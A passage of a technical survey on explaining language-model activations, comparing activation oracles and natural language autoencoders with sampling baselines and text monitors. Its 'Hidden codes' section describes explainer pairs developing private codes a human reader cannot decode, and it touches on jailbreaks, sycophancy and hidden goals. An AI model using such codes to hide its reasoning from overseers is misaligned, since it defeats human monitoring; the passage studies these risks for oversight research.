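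The study's third task, describing what a direction in activation space represents, does require the explainer to read a vector. Here too, the subject model had no advantage over a close relative. After training on descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's directions, the explainers also had to describe whole activations. Li, Guo and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted where the vector would be active. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, while Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The two Llama models' activations are almost identical, but Qwen's are unrelated to either. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 when it learned to translate the activations from scratch, and 33.8 when the researchers trained the translation beforehand.

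*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results follow from the architecture. A model already works in its own representational space, while any other model first has to align its space with the subject model's. This seems a better explanation than introspection for an advantage that a sibling model shares. Similar representations therefore make activations easier for an explainer to read, but similar knowledge and habits let it answer without reading them.

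Studies disagree about whether models have any advantage in explaining their own behavior when they do so in words, without injected activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behavior. Each model, when trained on the other's behavior, predicted that behavior as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage either, and a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behavior better than Llama could. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behavior more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones, did.

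*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behavior using a fixed set of target explanations. The models' behavior drifted during training, and their explanations matched the new behavior better than the targets did, although nothing in the training rewarded this. Resemblance to the original model can't explain this result, because a copy of the original would have missed the drift. An activation oracle is in the same position as that copy when it examines a fine-tuned subject model, so it has to rely on the activations to learn what fine-tuning changed.

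## Predicting the output compared with sampling the model

An explainer's description of an activation can be accurate but contain only information that people could have learned more simply. Anyone who can extract an activation can usually also have the subject model generate more text from the same point. A sampling baseline measures how much an observer would learn from reading that text.

### Setting up the comparison

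The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a question and a point in the text, take the activation there, and ask the explainer.
2. From the same point, have the subject model write $n$ continuations, using the same settings as in normal use.
3. Give a reader, usually another language model, the text so far and the continuations, and ask it the same question.
4. Grade both answers in the same way, against labels from runs that neither the explainer nor the reader saw.

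The last step prevents an easy mistake. If the label comes from one of the $n$ continuations, the reader has already seen the answer.

If the reader does as well as the explainer, the explainer may only have predicted the output. If the explainer does better, giving its answers to the reader as well would show how much those answers add. That amount is the gain $G_n$ defined earlier.

A fair comparison also has to fix the cost. An explainer that starts as a copy of the subject model spends about as much computation on each token it writes as the subject model does. If it writes $k$ answers of $L_Z$ tokens, the same number of generated tokens pays for

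$$n = \frac{k\,L_Z}{L_Y}$$

continuations of $L_Y$ tokens. One 50-token answer costs as much as five continuations of 10 tokens, or a hundredth of a 5,000-token chain of thought. Cost-matching therefore favors sampling when the question is about the next few words and favors the explainer when it is about the end of a long piece of reasoning. A full account would also charge the baseline for its reader and the explainer for its training.

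Estimating how far to trust an explainer from the agreement among 20 answers takes 20 times as much compute as generating one answer. Torrielli and colleagues found that a rescaled answer probability works as well and needs only one answer, provided that researchers have labeled examples for the rescaling.

The matched $n$ isn't always the relevant one. A team auditing a model before release may have enough time and compute to draw hundreds of samples per question, while a monitor that checks every reply probably doesn't have enough for even one. Reporting the baseline at several values of $n$ would cover both cases.

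### Resampling partway and asking the model

Sampling whole replies shows how often each outcome occurs, but not where in the reply it became likely. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled from points within GPT-3.5's answers and found single tokens after which one final answer suddenly became highly likely.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled the model to estimate how likely it was to show behaviors such as refusing a request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. They cut each response after every sentence and had the model finish it 10 times from each cut. The share of completions that show the behavior estimates its probability at that point. An explainer that reports "the model has just decided to refuse" would need to provide information that these estimates don't.

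Ten completions give only a rough estimate, though. In one example, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of complying with the request, and one that began "Alright, so I need to" had a 40% chance. With 10 completions each, we would expect about seven and four to comply, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A method that takes less compute is to interrupt the reasoning, add a phrase such as "So, the answer is:", and read the probabilities of the possible answers. This gives the whole distribution in a single step of the model. It is useful for testing whether a model has already settled on an answer, but the results depend on the phrase. When researchers compared five phrasings on Qwen3-32B, the rankings of sentences by uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.62.

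Asking the subject model directly is another control, which tests whether the model would tell us the information itself. Huang and colleagues used this baseline on jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model what it was thinking about, either as the next turn of the conversation or by showing it a transcript, with and without the harmful reply. For requests disguised as part of a dream, their decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases from the prompt's activations alone, while every other method stayed below 30%.

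Sampling would have done better here. To build this test, Huang and colleagues sampled up to 10 replies per prompt until GPT-5-mini judged that one contained the harmful content, and dropped the few prompts where none did. A reader as good as GPT-5-mini would have recognized every remaining case from those replies. Llama was a poor judge of its own transcript, so outperforming it didn't show that the information was hard to get.

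The main comparisons in other evaluations also don't include a reader that is given several continuations. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with black-box methods on models that keep a secret, and the best of these methods had the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is...". Bauer and colleagues and Jakkli and colleagues compared their oracles with models that read existing text. These comparisons can show that an oracle outperforms one particular reader, but not that it outperforms someone who ran the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that simpler methods may be enough for common problems. Their oracle could identify hallucinations from a single activation, but simple prompting could identify them too.

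### When sampling is too slow

An explainer could be useful when people need a forecast before the model acts. If an agent is about to delete files, a developer can sample the command without running it, so danger alone doesn't rule out sampling. In longer tasks, each step depends on what the computer returns, so sampling several steps ahead is harder and requires a realistic copy of the agent's environment. Even for a single reply, waiting for many long chains of thought may be impractical.

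Kortukov and colleagues tested whether activations could replace resampling. They trained linear probes on activations from the end of each sentence to predict the probabilities they had estimated by resampling. In 64% to 91% of cases, the probes correctly identified whether the behavior was more likely than not to occur. The probes' probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusals, prompt injections (instructions hidden in data the model is processing) and sycophancy.

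Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse at predicting behavior from earlier reasoning. A model may therefore use different representations for what it is likely to do and what it has already done. An explainer that learned mainly to describe existing text could have the same weakness as these probes.

But a forecast that takes little compute can also come from text. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters that receive a model's prompt, reasoning and answer as ordinary text. Each forecaster starts as a copy of the subject model and processes the text once. One of its tasks is to estimate how likely the subject model is to give the same answer again. The labels for this task come from 10 runs per prompt.

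For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the labels, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. Forecasting was less reliable on unfamiliar material. A forecaster for OLMo-3-7B-Think had correlations of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.005 on three datasets left out of training, until it received some training on them.

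Because the forecaster starts with the subject model's weights, it can recompute much of what the subject model computed. If an explainer is said to have a speed advantage, it should therefore beat a text reader trained this way, not only a frontier model that has never seen the subject model's reasoning.

### Rare outcomes

Samples can also miss what matters. If a behavior has probability $p$ in each continuation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

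$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of deleting a customer's records. A hundred samples would include at least one deletion with probability $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$, so about nine times in ten the observer would see no deletions.

| Probability of the behavior | Seen in 10 samples | Seen in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
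| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behavior is much rarer than one in $n$, the rate measured from $n$ samples is almost always zero. Sampling then can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

This calculation applies to behavior that is rare on a given prompt. If a model misbehaves on only one prompt in a million but always does so on that prompt, a single sample reveals the misbehavior once someone has the prompt. Finding the prompt is the hard part, and an explainer could help with that only if it took little enough compute to run on every prompt.

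Training an explainer to predict text only slightly penalizes errors about rare outcomes. If the explainer puts the chance of deletion at one in ten thousand when the true chance is one in a thousand, its average loss rises by only about 0.002 bits. Statistical methods are also an alternative to the explainer for predicting rare outcomes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual prompts are to elicit a behavior and extrapolates from the most extreme values, so the behavior doesn't have to occur first.

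### Causes

Samples alone don't show what caused an output, but editing the prompt can reveal some of the causes, as in the randomNum example. For their second task, Levy and colleagues removed one segment of a prompt at a time, ran the model 10 times on each version, and recorded how much less often it gave its original answer. This measures causes directly, but a prompt with 20 segments needs 200 extra runs, and removing one segment at a time could miss a cause that appears in two segments.

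Their forecaster learned to predict these effects from a single run. Its rank correlation for Qwen3.5-2B was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. Levy and colleagues conclude that much of the predictive information is in the reasoning text. But for OLMo, removing the reasoning while keeping the rest of the input in the same order lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the forecaster apparently needed little more than the prompt and the answer. The reasoning mattered much more for predicting whether a rerun would agree, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32.

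An explainer might still suggest a cause that nobody had thought to remove. Someone would then have to make the edit to check the suggestion, so the two methods would be used together.

### Next words and numbers

The activation oracle predicted the next tokens of a chain of thought only slightly better than a text reader did, with an F1 score of 38% against 30%. The text reader was also at a disadvantage, because it saw only the words at the probed positions.

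Neither score is enough to tell how the oracle compares with sampling the model. If the subject model always chooses its most likely token, one continuation reproduces the output exactly. If it samples at random, its continuations will differ, and a single sample would score the average F1 between two of them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* doesn't report this average, so 38% could be close to a single sample's score or far below it.

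One activation may also contain only limited information about later tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the token $k$ places ahead in the models' own continuations of ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was indistinguishable from guessing common words. The probes learned from only 1,000 passages and could detect only linear patterns, so the activations may contain more than the probes found. Still, an oracle that predicts 20 tokens of ordinary text from one activation probably generates much of the later part itself.

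Arithmetic is a stricter test because a plausible continuation can still be wrong. In Jakkli and colleagues' test, the oracle answered 10 for every problem, even 1 + 1. When the question was reworded, it mostly answered 12. Giving it activations from the whole prompt, instead of only from the tokens that open the reply, didn't fix this.

In this test, the sampling baseline is close to perfect and takes little compute. The reply is a short number, so the subject model can write it with about as much compute as the oracle needs to answer. The same is true of a choice between two options. Just before Qwen answered the moral dilemmas mentioned earlier, the oracle predicted whether it would write A or B with an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. Running Qwen for one more token would have shown the answer.

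### Explaining a change of course

Predicting why a model will backtrack is a better use for an oracle, because the reason may depend on many earlier steps. In the backtracking test described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the last 50 activations but 1.26 with the final one. At about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B, which read the full text. Bauer and colleagues, who ran the test, therefore recommend giving an oracle at least 20 activations before comparing it with a model that reads the text. A poor result from a single activation may only mean that the information was elsewhere.

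Even the higher score is low, and the reader had to guess the reason before the model wrote it. A sampling baseline would let the model continue for a sentence or two. Models often write the reason immediately, as in "Wait, maybe check another digit", so five short continuations could be enough. They would take roughly as much compute as the oracle's answer.

The samples would also show whether the question has a definite answer. If the continuations express doubt about different steps, a label taken from one of them depends partly on chance, and an oracle that correctly reported general uncertainty would lose points. If they all express doubt about the same step, the label is reliable, but sampling has already identified that step without the oracle.

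### Training on the model's own writing

Training oracles on the subject model's own chains of thought instead of web pages raised the AObench score only modestly, from 0.244 to 0.274. Bauer and colleagues expected this to help because the task is more solvable when the text to be predicted depends on what the model represents in its activations. It also trains the oracles on the kind of text that researchers will later use them to study.

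The experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, because replacing web pages with chains of thought changes both the author and the subject matter. Many AObench tests concern reasoning, so training on reasoning from any model might have helped. Training another oracle on chains of thought from a different model would separate the two effects. The new text is also heavy on mathematics, which could hide some of the benefit, and Bauer and colleagues think a more varied collection would be better.

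They also caution that an oracle's loss on text prediction falls very predictably with more training, but its usefulness may not improve, because the oracle might only be learning surface patterns in the text. Training on text the subject model generated doesn't remove this risk. It also trains the oracle to predict what sampling the model already provides, so the better the oracle scores, the more important it is to compare it with the sampling baseline.

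### Nine tasks with resampled answers

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026), built nine tasks to test methods meant to learn more from a chain of thought than a reader can. They avoid labels from single runs because one run doesn't show what a model tends to do. Seven tasks take labels from repeated runs, and the other two use the forced-answer method. Eight tasks use Qwen3-32B, and the self-deletion task uses Gemma 3 27B.

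The study compared text monitors, probes and a simpler classifier that used only word frequencies. The text monitors were versions of GPT-5.2 that read the reasoning, sometimes with a few labeled examples. The probes included linear probes and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activation. The main score multiplies the share of positive cases a method catches by the share of negative cases it correctly rejects, so random guessing gives 0.25. "Unfamiliar data" means the training or tuning examples came from a different kind of prompt than the test examples.

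| Question | Source of the label | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Will the reasoning end soon? | 50 continuations, at least 45 agreeing | Probes exceeded 0.90 AUC on unfamiliar data; monitors did worse than chance |
| Will Gemma use a self-deletion command? | 30 reruns of the next turn | Linear probes beat monitors on the main score but not clearly on AUC |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model reports? | 100 normal runs against 15 with the reasoning inserted | At most 0.48 on familiar data; near chance on unfamiliar data |
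| Did the user's opinion change the answer? | 50 runs with the opinion and 50 without | Linear probe 0.81 and best monitor 0.83, both falling to chance on unfamiliar data |
| Did a professor's hint change the answer? | 50 runs with the hint and 50 without | Monitors 0.77 and linear probe 0.66; on unfamiliar data, attention probe 0.67 and one monitor 0.46 |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | 200 runs | Most methods near chance on unfamiliar data |
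| Is this reasoning unusually long or short? | 200 runs | Monitors and the attention probe did best |
| How uncertain is the answer at this point? | Forced answer | Attention probe explained 42% of the variation; every method failed on unfamiliar data |
| Which earlier sentences can be removed? | Forced answer or next sentence, before and after removal | No method did well |

Seven of the tasks take their labels from repeated runs, so anyone who can rerun the model in the same way can get the answer by sampling. A high score from one chain of thought therefore shows that a method takes less compute than sampling, but not that it found something sampling can't. Forced answers also competed with the best methods. On the test of whether the user's opinion changed the answer, using them to measure the model's uncertainty at each sentence gave an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data. Ivanova and colleagues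 treat this as a shortcut, since a model can be easy to sway without deferring to the user.

The first task shows how a weak reader of the text can make activations seem more uniquely informative than they are. On unfamiliar data, or when they had to answer yes or no, the monitors predicted that the reasoning would end soon in 93% to 100% of cases, although the true rate was 50%. The word-frequency classifier far outperformed them, so the text contained the useful signal and GPT-5.2 failed to use it.

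Probes and the word-frequency classifier beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks, but they had trained on many labeled examples. The conference papers that grew out of this work differ in emphasis. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, with five tasks, stresses how well methods trained for a specific task can do. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the later nine-task version, finds that no method dominates. Monitors with optimized prompts and human reviewers often did no better than chance, while a combination of all the methods beat the humans on six of seven tasks.

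Ivanova and colleagues didn't test activation oracles on these tasks, but Bauer and colleagues later trained oracles on them directly. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. An oracle can combine information from many activations in ways that a linear probe can't, so either the activations contain little more information about these questions than the probes found, or the training didn't teach the oracles to use it. A probe takes much less compute to train and run, so an oracle's main advantage is on questions without labeled examples, which training on the tasks' own labels can't test.

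## Training on reconstruction instead of continuations

Natural language autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activation, so anything that changes it could be worth mentioning, even a belief that never affects what the subject model writes. Their explainers also describe activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider these unprompted statements stronger evidence than an oracle's answers, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests an answer.

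### From an activation to words and back

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is English text. The explainer, called the verbalizer, is a copy of the subject model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation $h$ in place of one token, and writes a description $z$ that is a few short paragraphs long. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only this description. It is also a copy of the subject model, but it stops at the layer that the activation came from. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

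Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 and train both models to minimize the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer (AV) needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and gradients from the reconstruction error can't pass back through them. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote before reinforcement learning.

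The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders typically started reinforcement learning at 0.3–0.4 and finished at 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

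This score weights a fact by how much it moves the vector, regardless of how much it matters to people. Suppose a model's suspicion about its user accounts for 0.1% of the variance. Reporting the suspicion would raise the score by about 0.001 at most, so an explanation could omit it or get it backwards and still score 0.7.

### Where text prediction comes back

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start on example descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these descriptions from snippets of text that broke off at random points. It was prompted to list the four or five features that mattered most for a language model predicting what came next. For a snippet about a Korean royal court that ended at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed.

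Claude had no access to the activation, so the verbalizer first learns to write Claude's guesses about what would help predict the next text. This is close to the target that reconstruction was supposed to replace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

These descriptions still influence the autoencoder after reinforcement learning. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) examined explanations of 40,000 activations from Gemma 3 12B. Almost all the explanations its author read had the same three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the text with a comment, and the final token with a guess at what would follow. The warm-start prompt had asked for the end of the text to be described last. Deleting the first two parts harmed the reconstruction only a little, while deleting the third harmed it much more.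 The test doesn't separate the effect of the final token from that of the guess, but both are mainly information about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared reconstruction with text prediction as preparation for answering questions. They fine-tuned activation oracles from verbalizers and from models trained to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding an activation. Both kinds of preparation helped. The text-trained oracles were often competitive and took less compute to train, although some ignored the question and repeated the preceding text. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and a verbalizer that had only been warm-started sometimes did better than one trained further. These tests may be too easy to reveal an advantage, since a model that read the full input would probably do well on their original versions.

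### Starting from false descriptions

If the warm start supplied only a writing style, reinforcement learning should be able to correct bad content. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only what Claude wrote.

In the simplest test, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so praise for Carthage took up space that could have held information useful to the reconstructor.

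The researchers then prompted Claude to write false statements related to each text. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new snippets. It counted claims as plausible if they were true of the text, and gave partial credit.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
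| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start almost caught up with the ordinary one in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less truthful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites the experiment as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select explanations that readers can take at face value.

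One possible reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to lie. One text, an announcement of a Latin American textile workshop, broke off at "wheat". Claude invented Portuguese origins for the craft but quoted "wheat" correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each ordinary description reached 0.67.

False claims can also help the reconstructor. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and battles for texts about kings, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the invention. This would explain why training removed the remarks about Carthage but kept the falsehoods. The falsehoods varied with the text, while the remarks about Carthage carried little information about which activation the verbalizer had received.

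Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers used 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. A larger model might recover better from a false start. Even their ordinary autoencoder was much less truthful than Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, for which 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were plausible. Yet the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61), so explaining more variance doesn't necessarily make an autoencoder more truthful.

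### Hidden codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a code, in which the words mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human. Denamganaï proves that the score can't rule this out. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent, reversible rewriting of explanations, such as exchanging "cat" and "dog" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, the reconstruction is exactly the same:

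$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}$$

A human would now read about dogs wherever the original explanation mentioned cats. The proof shows that such a pair could exist, but not that training tends to produce one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by rewriting explanations before the reconstructor read them. They shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. If the reconstructor depended on unusual wording or word order, the score should have dropped sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarizing an explanation or removing its contradictions had a larger effect, as expected, because those changes remove information. Codes are still a realistic risk, because some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text while their scores rose.

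These rewrites would miss a code made of false claims. If the reconstructor uses an invented king's name to help recover the activation, a French translation will still contain the name. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in a small artificial setting, where stories and marketplace scenes came from templates and the correct description was always known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording.

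Dingeto then scored the same explanations with a second reconstructor, trained without the pair's output. The share of coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but true claims still mattered. If the second reconstructor were just worse overall, true claims would probably have mattered less too.

Denamganaï tried a similar exchange with Anthropic's released autoencoders. Gemma's reconstructor was as good as Qwen's at using Qwen's explanations to pick out true statements about a conversation. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's, at least on statements in their original wording. Gemma's explainer and reconstructor therefore seem to have developed some private conventions.

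### How much individual claims matter

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The reconstruction score is therefore somewhat related to whether the claims are true, but the effect was so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

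Instead of deleting a claim $c$, Dingeto changed it to a false alternative and measured the drop in a reconstruction score $\tilde{r}$:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

$z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with that claim changed. The score is 0 for reconstructions compared with the wrong activations and 1 for perfect reconstructions. Explanations from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so most of it seems to come from the general subject of the text.

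The 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Some details may also have been missing from the activations, since Dingeto's probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. True claims can still matter more on average, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, even though most specific claims matter very little.

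In two studies, more training did not reduce the rate of false claims, although a reduction might be expected if such claims contribute less to the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat for Claude. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose when autoencoders for three open models were retrained. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with variance explained during training, but both could rise with training without one causing the other. In Anthropic's four released autoencoders for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. The studies used different models and judges, so both the flat and the rising rates could be correct.

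### Identifying a state without explaining it

Suppose that every claim about the text were true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction still wouldn't verify what most people want from an explanation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation gets a high score if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
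2. For this, the explanation has to identify which state the model is in, but it doesn't have to describe what that state does.
3. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives a state is the role that state plays in producing the output.
4. A high score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

An explanation might say that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the claim about bad news were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. A false claim that left the vector nearly unchanged would score about as well.

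An experiment on the model's internal state could tell these claims apart. When earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas. Replacing it with one of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, as expected if the model was using that representation to find the capital.

Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results the same way. A false claim related to the text helps more than an unrelated one because it points to a nearby activation, and true claims help most because they usually point to the nearest one. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the test didn't cover claims about what a state does.

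The autoencoder's design gives another reason to accept the second premise. An activation depends only on earlier layers, but its role depends on what later layers do with it. Two models with identical early layers and different later ones would produce the same activation for a given text. The same explanation would therefore get the same score for both, even if the activation led one model to refuse and the other to comply.

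This argument limits what the score can guarantee, but it doesn't show that the explanations are usually wrong. Identifying a state may also overlap with describing its role. For example, if a model has planned to end a line with "rabbit", naming the plan may be the shortest way to identify the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat explanations as hypotheses and test them with methods other than the score, including edits to an explanation that change the model's output.

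Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but point out that the evidence comes from changing the model, not from the reconstruction score. They propose making such tests routine. A researcher would edit a claim about a state's role and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction didn't change, the claim would count as unverified. If it did, the researcher could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the subject model's activation and check whether the model behaved as the claim predicts. A successful test would still have several possible explanations, since the model might respond to the added vector as it would to a new instruction.

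Given this concession, the disagreement is mostly about how people use the explanations. Anthropic titled its announcement of the method "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld worry that policymakers will treat fluent descriptions as testimony. Their argument matters most for hidden goals and deception, where independent checks are hardest to find.

### Rewarding more than the best single guess

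Lek and colleagues address a different weakness. An explanation usually fits many activations, but squared error rewards only the best single guess. If $H$ is the unknown activation, $u$ the guess and $\mu(z)$ the average of the activations that fit explanation $z$, all with $H$ and $u$ of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

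The lowest reconstruction error that an explanation allows depends only on the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" provides one bit of information by ruling out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the explanation, and training doesn't reward it.

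Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the true activation, and asks it to estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, knowing that the answer is east or west settles the matter. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

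Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation. A higher $\lambda$ means less noise. In the example with four directions, the reward for the explanation is now about one bit.

Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models. A judge model given only an explanation answered questions about the source text, picked the true continuation from ten options, and predicted whether the subject model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Another judge checked the explanation's claims against the source text. Figures are percentages, except writing defects, which are counts per explanation.

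| Model and reward | Source questions | Continuation | Behavior | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, squared error | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, squared error | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
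| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 8 to 17 percentage points. It did this mainly by preventing the increase that occurs during ordinary training, so the share stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

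They also tested whether explanations contained more than the general topic, using pairs of similar texts that gave different answers to the same two-option question. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Late in training, the right explanation reduced the judge's loss by about 0.4 to 0.7 bits, while the other text's explanation increased it by 1.3 to 2.7 bits. Most of the gap between right and wrong explanations therefore came from the wrong one misleading the judge.

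None of these scores measures insight beyond the text. The judge that checked for unsupported claims skipped predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation. The questions were about the source, its continuation or the subject model's reply, all of which people can obtain without an explainer. The continuation scores also show that explanations trained to rebuild activations still contain enough information to identify the next text, although the topic alone may often have been enough to pick the right one from the ten options.

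Rewarding agreement with the source text could reduce invented claims more directly. Lek and colleagues decided against it because it would favor what the text contains over what an explainer can extract from the activation. Dingeto instead proposes training the subject model to keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe. In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small model, an independent probe distinguished the verbalizer's true claims about those facts from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, so the probe can't check claims about anything they didn't include.

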